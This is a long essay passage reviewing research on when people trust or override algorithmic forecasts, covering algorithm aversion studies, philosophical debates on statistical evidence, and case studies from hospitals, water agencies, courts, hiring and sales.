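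Of the people who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen it forecast, although in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance once the researchers excluded people who had seen the model do worse. Even among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it forecast chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

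In Study 4, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and the effect was still there, so wounded pride can't fully explain it. But these participants chose the model more often than those in Study 1, which suggests that people are more reluctant to give up their own judgment than someone else's.

Part of the loss of confidence in the model was a sensible correction. Participants in Study 3b who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got six. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but the true figure was about two. Those who had seen the model were more realistic about it, although they still expected too much. Most of them still made the mistake of betting on the human, even though they were about equally confident in both forecasters.

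### A little control goes a long way

Participants in those studies had to accept the model's forecasts entirely or not at all, a harsher choice than most workplaces offer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later set of experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, let some people change the model's output. In the first study, 288 people predicted high-school students' scores on a maths test. The researchers told them that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

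When participants could not alter the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 73% when they could replace 10 of its 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles. Those in the last group who chose the model adjusted its forecasts by only 4.7 percentiles on average. A further study found that the size of the permitted change hardly mattered, so people seemed to value having some say more than how much they had.

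The groups that could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts and earned more, because people stayed with a model they would otherwise have rejected. This doesn't show that their adjustments improved on the model, and Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which adjustments often made forecasts worse. The result supports allowing small human adjustments to an automatic system as a way to win acceptance, but it provides little evidence about whether the system would decide worse without them.

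In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encountered the algorithm had a larger effect, at 0.55. The changes they consider most promising include telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful. Such information may increase reliance on a bad algorithm as much as on a good one.

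### When people prefer the algorithm

People do not always resist algorithmic advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to estimate something, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and let them revise their estimate after receiving advice. People moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

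The two sets of findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and her colleagues mostly gave people an algorithm's advice without showing them its past mistakes. People in Dietvorst's experiments who hadn't seen the model perform were also fairly willing to use it and had more confidence in it than in themselves.

*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer an AI system to a human only if they think the system is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to the individual. When both conditions held, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favoured humans by 0.50. This means a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time when both conditions held, and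 about 36% of the time when they didn't.

MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) notes that patients may prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel the diagnosis should take account of their own circumstances, whereas people readily accept AI forecasts of share prices. By the same reasoning, a town's residents would probably mind an automatic flood gate less than an automatic parole decision. The meta-analysis also found stronger aversion in more educated countries. Comparisons between countries are weak evidence about individuals, but this finding counts against the idea that people refuse forecasts simply because they don't understand them.

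Both conditions concern what people believe, so they predict what people will accept, not whether people are right to accept it. People can also trust a machine too much, which researchers call automation bias.

### Some mistakes are more telling than others

Dietvorst and colleagues treated the loss of confidence as an error, because the model was still more accurate on average. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) looked instead at the kind of mistake people had seen. A blatant mistake is one that even someone with little expertise can confidently recognise.

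Across four experiments, people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a blatant mistake. Blatant mistakes put them off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, both for a predictive model and for a language model solving reasoning problems. In the two experiments that also tested reliance on other people, participants avoided a person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. Another experiment repeated an influential earlier study and suggested that blatant mistakes contributed to people's aversion to algorithms in that study too.

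This makes the reaction look less like a prejudice against machines, and sometimes it may be good reasoning. If a flood forecasting system gives a 1% chance of flooding when water is already in the streets, the operator learns that it can miss something obvious and may miss other things for the same reason. A better average score wouldn't settle whether to trust the system, because average accuracy is a poor guide to how much harm errors do. But people who notice only the mistakes that look silly will overlook a system that is subtly wrong every day, even though subtle errors of the same size do just as much harm.

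### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the most famous argument for overriding a formula, meaning departing from what it recommends. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stay with 90%. The argument for letting people override formulas runs like this:

1. A formula uses only the kinds of facts that its designers gave it.
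2. Now and then, a person learns some other fact that almost settles the matter.
3. People can tell facts like this from facts that only seem important.
4. They should therefore be free to override the formula when they learn one.

Hardly anybody disputes the first two steps, but the third is a problem. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which experts saw a formula's conclusion and could depart from it. They found that the experts made too many exceptions and would generally have done better by following the formula.

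Unjustified overrides can do more harm than the justified ones do good. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go to the cinema on each of 100 evenings and is right on 90. A friend overrides it on ten evenings, twice because the professor has a broken leg and eight times because the professor looks tired. If the formula would have been right on seven of those eight, the friend corrects three mistakes and introduces seven. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, even though the friend spotted every broken leg.

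Grove and Meehl say that professionals often claim to use both a formula and their own judgment, which might seem safer. Someone then has to decide in advance which prevails when the two disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school can't both admit and reject the applicant.

Whether to allow an override can depend on its direction. A flood at the chemical plant costs 50 times as much as a shutdown, so an engineer who shuts the plant against a reassuring forecast breaks even if one such shutdown in 50 prevents a flood. An engineer who keeps it running against an alarming forecast must be right 49 times out of 50 to break even. An engineer with mediocre judgment might therefore deserve the power to shut the plant but not the power to keep it open. The case for allowing an override is much stronger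 here than in the cinema example, where a wrong guess is equally bad in either direction.

The argument is somewhat narrower for AI forecasters. Meehl's formula could not look up new information, but the leading systems search for current information before they answer and would probably find a report that a famous professor had broken a leg. The facts they still can't find are mostly local and unrecorded, such as a jammed gate or water coming through a wall. Anyone who defends a human check on these grounds should be able to explain what information the person will have that the system lacks.

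### Can statistics justify a verdict?

Some people object to forecasts even when they know no decisive fact that the forecast missed. Grove and Meehl often heard the objection that statistics describe groups, whereas a doctor or judge deals with a unique person. They reply with a thought experiment in which a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers. One revolver has one bullet in its six chambers and the other has five bullets. The odds clearly matter, even though the prisoner will play only once.

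This reply seems decisive about one's own risks. It is still difficult to know which group to use, as Grove and Meehl accept, because the same patient may belong to one group that usually recovers and another that usually doesn't. The reply also doesn't explain why courts, which have to decide about other people, refuse to treat some quite high probabilities as enough.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the standard example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. There are no ticket stubs or witnesses. The organiser picks one spectator and sues for the price of admission. A civil court is supposed to find for the organiser if the claim is more likely than not to be true. The chance that this spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, so the organiser should apparently win. By the same reasoning, the organiser could win against everyone in the stands, including the 499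 who paid.

Most people think the organiser should lose. Many would still hesitate if only ten people had paid, which would make the probability 99%, so the problem isn't just that 50.1% is a narrow margin. Someone who cared only about probabilities would find it very strange that the same people would accept the word of a witness who says they saw the spectator climb the fence, even if such witnesses are wrong one time in five.

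Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a verdict needs evidence with the right causal connection to what the defendant did. If the spectator climbed the fence, that caused the witness to report it, but the attendance figures have no such connection to this spectator's behaviour. A forecast from upstream rain gauges would do well by this standard, because the rain that the gauges measure also causes the flood, while a forecast that repeated the historical flood rate would do badly.

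David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask how the evidence would have differed if the defendant were innocent. The witness would probably have said something else, but the attendance figures would have been practically the same. They call evidence like the witness's testimony "sensitive". They want it in court because, if attendance figures alone were enough to hold people liable, a spectator who bought a ticket would be as likely to lose in court as one who climbed the fence, and the law would give nobody a reason to pay. An agent that refuses loans because of an applicant's postcode has the same defect, since the applicant can't improve the score by repaying debts on time.

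Lara Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014) traces the puzzle to the difference between being confident of something and believing it. Suppose a phone goes missing from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The chance that Jake took it is about 91%. It would still be wrong to blame him, because blame requires believing that he did it, and a crime statistic can justify high confidence without justifying that belief.

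Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a court must know that the defendant is probably liable, and that evidence for a high probability isn't enough to give it that knowledge. Someone judging a person should keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the general pattern. The attendance figures don't rule out that this spectator is one of the 499 who paid, so the court doesn't have the knowledge it needs.

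These accounts disagree on much, but they all concern holding a person responsible. Opening a flood gate accuses nobody, and a town that waited for the evidence a court requires would flood. The puzzle therefore gives little reason to distrust automatic action at the dam, but strong reason to distrust an agent that freezes a customer's account because similar customers often commit fraud, even if its probability is correct. Many real uses fall in between. A bank that holds a payment for an hour and asks the customer to confirm it is mostly managing risk, while a bank that closes the account comes close to declaring the customer guilty.

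### Acting only on what one knows

A more sweeping objection would apply to floods as well. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend a close link between knowledge and action in *Knowledge and Action* (2008). Applied to forecasts, the argument goes:

1. People may treat something as a reason for acting only if they know it.
2. A forecast that leaves any real doubt does not let them know what will happen.
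3. They may therefore not treat the forecast outcome as a reason for acting.

The first step explains some ordinary judgments quite well. Suppose someone sells a lottery ticket for a penny before the draw, reasoning that it is going to lose. It almost certainly will, but the reasoning is flawed, and a natural explanation is that the seller doesn't know the ticket will lose.

If the argument ruled out all action on forecasts, however, it would rule out nearly everything people do. They wear seat belts without knowing that they'll crash, and insure houses that will probably never burn. The plant's manager doesn't know whether a flood will come today, so the argument would forbid both shutting the plant down and keeping it running, even though the manager has to do one or the other.

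Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the probability is what people need to know in risky cases. The lottery seller could reasonably compare the tiny chance of winning with the price of the ticket, and the manager could shut the plant because there is a 3% chance of a flood. Moss develops a similar view, that people can have probabilistic knowledge without knowing what will happen.

With this repair, the principle allows the use of forecasts but sets a standard for the forecaster to meet. To know that the chance of a flood is 3%, the manager would need good reason to trust that figure, such as a long record of similar forecasts that turned out to be calibrated. But such a record is hardest to build where the stakes are highest, so the plants where a reliable probability matters most are often those where nobody can claim to know it.

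The principle doesn't explain what a manager should do without knowing the probability. The manager still has to run the plant or shut it, and a rule that limits the worst case, like those of Rothblum and Yona or Kiyani and colleagues, helps more with that choice than a ban on acting without knowledge.

### Predictions about people

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the objection furthest where people are concerned. Her book *Prophecy* (2026) compares today's algorithms with oracles and astrologers. According to a review in Publishers Weekly, the book's criticism ranges from loan approvals to missile strikes.

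The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) reports Véliz's argument that there are no facts about the future because it doesn't exist yet. Véliz accepts that some things have calculable probabilities but argues that human behaviour doesn't, so predictions about it are guesses. The book's central lesson is that "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." People treat guesses about behaviour as knowledge, which gives whoever makes them influence over the people they describe.

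Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics The Perils of AI Predictions* quotes Véliz as writing that if companies and governments weren't trying to predict people's lives, they would have less interest in watching and controlling them. According to Penguin's summary of *Prophecy*, predictions about humans tend to fulfil themselves, so a free society needs better preparation rather than more prediction.

Véliz's opening claim, that the future contains no facts, is weak. It would apply equally to tomorrow's flood, and Véliz doesn't object to all forecasting. A 30% forecast also doesn't assert that the event will happen, and such forecasts can be well or badly calibrated even if the future isn't settled. This holds for forecasts about people too, as Burgess's work on parolees showed. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, adds that Véliz relies on statistical patterns in human affairs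 when they are useful, as when she points out that most books sell almost no copies. Cohen is also unimpressed by her advice to step back from worldly power and live in the present, which would be poor guidance for someone trying to stop a war.

The claims about power are much stronger. A forecaster can be calibrated about parole violations and still serve a parole board that counts only the crimes it might be blamed for and ignores the years that harmless prisoners lose. Wrongly denying parole is also hard to detect, because a prisoner who stays in prison has no chance to prove the forecast wrong. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *New book by Dr Carissa Véliz explores the power of prediction* says the book warns that forecasts can obscure accountability. Automatic action makes this worse because it removes the parole officer whom a prisoner could ask for reasons.

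None of this shows that a human decision would be fairer. A parole officer also has power over the prisoner, and also predicts what the prisoner will do, but doesn't have to state a probability.

### The forecast inside a refusal

This last point is the main reply to everyone who refuses to use forecasts. Grove and Meehl used it to answer clinicians who said their job was to change behaviour, not predict it. Anyone who picks a treatment is predicting that it will make a good outcome more likely than the alternatives would. Doing nothing is also a choice that depends on a prediction. A manager who ignores the forecasts and keeps the plant running every day is acting as if the chance of a flood were always below 2%, while shutting it every day would treat the chance as always above 2%. On this view, people who refuse to use a stated forecast replace it with an unstated one that is probably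 worse.

The reply is right about inaction, but its "probably worse" claim needs separate evidence. The studies since Burgess provide plenty of that evidence for predictions about parole or college grades. They don't show that using a given forecast is better than ignoring it, and for some patients, at some thresholds, using Rothblum and Yona's brain-injury model was no better than ignoring it.

It also misreads some refusals. The court that dismisses the rodeo organiser's claim can agree that the chance the spectator didn't pay is 50.1%, or even 99%, and still hold that this is the wrong kind of reason for making someone pay. A town that builds a higher sea wall because it distrusts daily flood forecasts still needs a rough idea of how often floods happen, but it doesn't need a new forecast every day. The wall is a sensible form of the preparation that Véliz recommends.

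When a decision depends on the probability, people can check a stated forecast against what happens, which is an advantage whether or not the forecast is accurate. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinic could have a trainee or a clerk tally its hits and misses, and after a few hundred cases would know how good its predictions were. It could do the same for staff who preferred their own judgment, if they wrote their predictions down. For parole decisions, a tally like that could settle much of the argument over whether a formula or an expert predicts better. At a plant where floods are rare, a few hundred daily forecasts would include too few floods to show whether the forecaster or the engineer who overrules it was right.

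## What happened when institutions were given forecasts?

Hospitals, water agencies, companies and courts have had formal forecasts for decades, so there is a record of what people did with them. It is easy to confuse whether people used the forecasts with whether overriding them made decisions better or worse. For example, a water manager may decide well by ignoring a poor forecast, and a judge who studies every risk score still decides badly if she overrides the wrong ones.

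### Hospitals

In 1972, F. T. de Dombal and a team in Leeds tested a computer program on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program diagnosed about 92% of them correctly, compared with 80% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient. A few years later, outside experts rated antibiotic recommendations from MYCIN, a program written at Stanford, and from the university's infection specialists. The experts didn't know which recommendations came from the program, and they rated MYCIN's recommendations at least as highly as the specialists'.

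Neither program became standard in hospital care. A doctor who wanted MYCIN's advice had to sit at a terminal and answer a long series of questions about the patient, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if the advice did harm.

Hospital software now issues warnings automatically, and doctors dismiss many of them. A 2006 review found that they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many alerts concern risks that doctors already know about or drug combinations that rarely do harm, so the override rate alone can't show whether the doctors or the alerts were at fault.

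Hospitals have also adopted forecasts that performed poorly. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a study that tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic later released a revised version that hospitals can train on their own patients' data.

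The most likely reason for the difference is convenience, and accuracy seems to have mattered little. The sepsis model came with software that hospitals had already bought, whereas the older programs required doctors to change how they worked.

### Water managers

By the mid-1990s, forecasters could predict some effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, up to a year ahead, and they expected water managers to use the forecasts eagerly. In *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps*, Rayner, Lach and Ingram (2005) describe more than 120 interviews at water institutions in southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area, where they found very little use of the forecasts.

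The managers usually explained that the forecasts were unreliable. Their concern was reasonable, because the forecasts were only slightly more likely than not to predict correctly whether a region's rainfall or temperature would be above, at or below average. But only one of the people interviewed had direct knowledge of the forecasts' accuracy. Several wanted at least 90% confidence, yet could hardly say why they had chosen that figure or what it meant. For a cheap precaution, the decision threshold might be far below 90%.

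*Feeling at risk matters* (2005), a survey of managers in South Carolina and Pennsylvania, gives another reason to doubt their explanation. It found that managers who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who considered them unreliable.

Rayner and colleagues found a better explanation in what would happen to a manager afterwards. People expect water to come out of the tap, so a well-run water agency gets no attention. One sign of success, according to the managers, was that "the customers aren't storming the building". Their answers implied the following consequences for anyone deciding whether to try a new method:

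| | Established procedure | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Things go well | Nobody notices: "business as usual" | Nobody notices: "why bother?" |
| Things go badly | Some attention: "soon forgotten" | A great deal of attention: "heads will roll" |

For a manager in this position, the new method has no advantage in either row. A perfectly calibrated forecast wouldn't change that, because it would lower the chance of a bad outcome but the manager would still get no credit for good ones. The manager's own losses justify never acting, even if the public's losses would justify acting at a probability of 20%.

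The same fear of blame could also make managers act on forecasts. Emergency managers who said they would need proof of accuracy had still sandbagged buildings before the 1997 El Niño, because the public was worried and ignoring a famous warning would have looked worse than preparing unnecessarily. Other managers preferred to know less, because a forecast created duties they would not otherwise have had. The construction manager at one Californian utility had to take disruptive measures against erosion whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held the manager responsible for damage from storms the forecasters missed, so more accurate forecasts would only have made the job harder.

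Some obstacles were unrelated to blame. The forecasts covered whole regions, but rain in California can fall in one canyon and miss the next. Operators of dams used for flood control also had to follow "rule curves" set by the US Army Corps of Engineers, which limit how much water a reservoir may hold. They could not exceed that limit just because they had an excellent forecast.

*Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) reports on researchers' return to the Pacific Northwest after about 15 years. Forecasts three to five days ahead had become very much a part of water decisions, but managers still treated seasonal forecasts mainly as background.

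### A dam that now uses forecasts

The dam at Lake Mendocino in northern California is a real version of the one in the earlier examples. For 66 years, its flood rules required operators to release water after a storm to make room for the next one, whether or not another storm was coming. According to Sonoma Water's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025), officials signed a new manual in October 2025 that lets operators keep some of that water when forecasts indicate that it is safe. They can store up to 11,650 acre-feet, about 14 million cubic metres, in space otherwise reserved for floods.

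This approach, called forecast-informed reservoir operations, requires a much less demanding forecast than planning a whole season does. Talbot and Yeates (2026) explain in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* that operators need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. They therefore need to know about a dangerous storm three to five days ahead. Forecasts of heavy rain are also most accurate in the American West, because much of the heavy rain there comes from long bands of moist air that forecasters can track across the Pacific. The same approach would be riskier in the central and southeastern states, where these forecasts are worse.

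The manual also limits the damage a bad forecast could do. Based on storage figures from Talbot and Yeates, keeping the full extra amount in winter still leaves about three quarters of the flood space empty.

The results so far are good. In the very dry 2020 water year, the approach increased storage by 19%, and Sonoma Water believes the extra water probably kept the reservoir from running dry in October 2021. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, published by a research centre that helped develop the method, puts the total gain at Lake Mendocino and nearby Lake Sonoma at 130,500 acre-feet since 2017. Talbot and Yeates value the extra water from the pilot sites at $124.8 million, compared with $93.4 million spent on research. Both lead parts of the programme, and their figure excludes any change in flood risk. Nine or ten years is also too short to learn how the dam would fare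 in a once-a-century flood.

This case doesn't clearly support automatic action, because the new manual gives people more discretion than the old rule did. The old rule automatically determined releases from the calendar and the water level, with no room for judgment about the weather. RRFC, the local flood control district, describes the forecasts behind the new manual as "deterministic", meaning they give a single predicted flow rather than a range of probabilities, and notes that the Corps' operators keep full control.

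The manual also changed the operators' incentives. Rayner and colleagues had noted that a procedure endorsed by the Corps protects whoever follows it. An operator who holds back water because of a reassuring forecast is now following established procedure, so a mistake belongs in the milder column of the table. The change came slowly. The Corps first allowed the use of forecasts for planning in 2016, but still told operators to base releases on observed conditions as far as practicable. In 2024, Congress told the Corps to build forecasts into any manual it updates, as far as practicable.

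### Companies and intelligence agencies

Several large companies have run internal prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts on matters such as sales and launch dates. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied those at Google, Ford and Koch Industries in *Corporate Prediction Markets*. Such markets have few traders and weak incentives, and some traders have a stake in the outcome. Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) summarises the results: despite some biases, the markets forecast better than the companies' other methods. At best, their mean squared error was about a quarter lower than the experts'.

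Information Transfer Economics (2015) relates that the economist Robin Hanson, a longtime advocate of these markets, replied that it depends what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them. Poor accuracy is an unlikely explanation. Interest may have faded because trading takes up employees' time. But a market also makes doubts public, and a manager who has promised a product by June won't welcome a price that shows the whole company a 20% chance of meeting that date. If that is why the companies discontinued the markets, more accurate ones would have been even less welcome.

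Intelligence agencies have had a similar difficulty with numbers. In 1951, American analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA official, later asked them what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed attaching numerical ranges to such words, but many colleagues resisted.

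Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, argues that vague words are safer for the person using them. An analyst who wrote "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whether or not an attack happens, while one who wrote 70% will look wrong if there is no attack, even if their forecasts are well calibrated. But nobody can calculate whether to act on a forecast of "serious possibility".

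### Judges in Kentucky

A change in Kentucky's courts helps to separate the effect of a forecast from that of official advice. Before June 2011, judges deciding the terms of a defendant's release before trial saw a score for the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Afterwards, they saw the same score but also received a recommendation to be lenient if it was below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023).

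Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that this advice increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The judges already had the scores, so new information about risk can't easily explain the change. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official advice was to release. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since some judges may not have known how to act on a score until someone turned it into a recommendation.

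The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who also studied the 2011 reform, found only a small overall rise in the number of people released, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The two findings are compatible, because a reform can have a large effect on borderline cases but a small effect across a whole court system. They suggest that advice to use a forecast can have less effect over time than its designers hoped.

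### Do judges' overrides help?

It is hard to measure whether overrides improve decisions, especially in bail cases. As with parole, nobody learns whether a person who stayed in jail would have been safe to release. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem in a study of 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk and recommended detention for the riskiest 16%. Judges overrode its recommendations in 18% of all cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

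The method relies on the court having assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so that each judge saw similar defendants. For any risk score, some judges released nearly everyone at or below it. The misconduct rate among those defendants is close to the rate the court would see if it released everyone up to that score, and the researchers estimated the remaining difference by extrapolating from the pattern across judges. This gave them an estimate of how the algorithm would have done on its own.

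They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm's choices were the 83 it scored as least risky. They therefore counted a judge as making mistakes only for choosing the wrong people to release, not for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

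These better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest did, and for apparently similar defendants. They also had similar experience and politics, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

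Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so their useful extra information was mostly on paper rather than an impression of the defendant's character. A newer system might be able to read that information too. The study therefore supports a permanent human role less strongly than the success of the best judges might suggest.

Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to reliably identify the best tenth. That makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm.

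### Hiring and sales

Hiring managers seem to have the same trouble as judges. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skill service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the researchers looked for cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was still available. Workers stayed about 15% longer once a firm used the test. But the more often managers went against its ratings, the sooner their hires tended to leave, even when comparing managers who had similar applicants to choose from.

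If those managers had known something important about the people they favoured, their exceptions should have produced better hires. But the study measured quality mainly by how long people stayed, and a manager could reasonably prefer an excellent worker who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays.

The evidence from sales forecasts is more mixed, and it shows which kinds of override tend to help. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) uses more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain, three manufacturers and a retailer. Software forecast demand for each product, and staff could then change the forecast. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). The retailer changed only 8–14%, probably because it had over 26,000 to make every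 week.

At the manufacturers, planners' changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped more than small ones, perhaps because planners usually had a good reason for making them. Reductions helped much more than increases. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600 units, a planner raises it to 650, and customers buy 580. If the companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6.

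A company could act on this finding without knowing which of its planners were accurate. It could allow reductions to the forecast freely and ask for written evidence before an increase. This is similar to letting an engineer shut down the chemical plant but not keep it running, although the plant's rule is there because one kind of mistake is more serious, while in the sales offices one kind was more common.

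When the retailer's planners raised the software's forecasts, the average error rose from 32% to 65%. But the planners weren't trying to predict demand. They wanted enough stock to avoid running out, so if the software forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550. This may well have been a sensible decision about stock, but they recorded it as a forecast. Anyone who later read "550" as expected demand would have been misled, and an automatic ordering system that added its own safety margin would have counted the margin twice.

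Later research found that planners did not do much better. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) combined six studies with about 147,000 forecasts. Planners' changes to the forecasts typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.

The evidence from medicine is divided too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from treatment guidelines. Another study they cite found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines, perhaps because they know more. Departing from a guideline calls for the same kind of judgment as departing from a forecast.

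### People and AI together

Override studies look at people who already have the final say, but other experiments also measure how well the person and the AI system each do alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

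Whether people and an AI system did better together depended on which was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI system alone by 0.54 when the system was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and people with the system's help 69%. In another experiment with the same design, on identifying birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

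Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong, while those who are bad at it reject good advice along with bad. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

This is evidence against the idea that a human check will become more useful as AI forecasts improve. A reviewer who forecasts much worse than the system is like the participants judging hotel reviews. The duty engineer at a dam may still resemble the birdwatchers on some matters, such as whether a gate sounds wrong, but be very bad at judging whether a 30% chance of flooding should have been 20%.

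The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images and includes the language models behind most AI agents. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they report results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison, in standard deviations | Experiments to mid-2023, mostly older kinds of AI | Generative AI, October 2026 |
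|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A shortfall of 0.35 means that if one result were picked at random from each side, the combination's would be better about 40% of the time. The gap is somewhat larger than before, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, so this isn't evidence that combinations have become worse.

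The newer figure has some weaknesses. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects come from experiments that also tested the AI system alone, and those experiments may not be typical. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so most of the models tested are probably older than those now in use. If current models are further ahead of people on decision tasks, the earlier pattern implies a larger shortfall today, but these results don't show whether it is larger.

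Dividing the work looks more promising than having both parties make the same decision. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results, including when compared with the better of the two alone. This is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments with a division of work fixed in advance. Still, the pattern makes sense. At the dam, software could estimate the chance of a flood while the engineer reports whether the gate works and whether anyone is on the riverbank below, so neither would need to second-guess the other's part.

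### What else decision-makers answer for

Most of these studies count an override as a mistake if it makes the measured outcome worse. That was fair in the bail study, because the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. But a judge passing sentence must also consider what punishment the person deserves, which a reoffending score doesn't measure. The retailer's planners also had a different aim, which an outsider could easily mistake for incompetence.

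Holding people more strictly to account doesn't necessarily make them use forecasts better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow algorithmic advice to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves from the one kind of mistake that voters would hear about, and defendants spent the weeks before an election in jail as a result.

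Water managers who protect themselves can also serve the public. Rayner and colleagues warn that relying on forecasts to run a water system more efficiently could save money in ordinary years and lose all those savings in one drought or flood. A manager who keeps a large reserve for fear of being fired may be giving a city roughly the margin of safety it would have chosen, even though the reserve would look wasteful judged by average costs.

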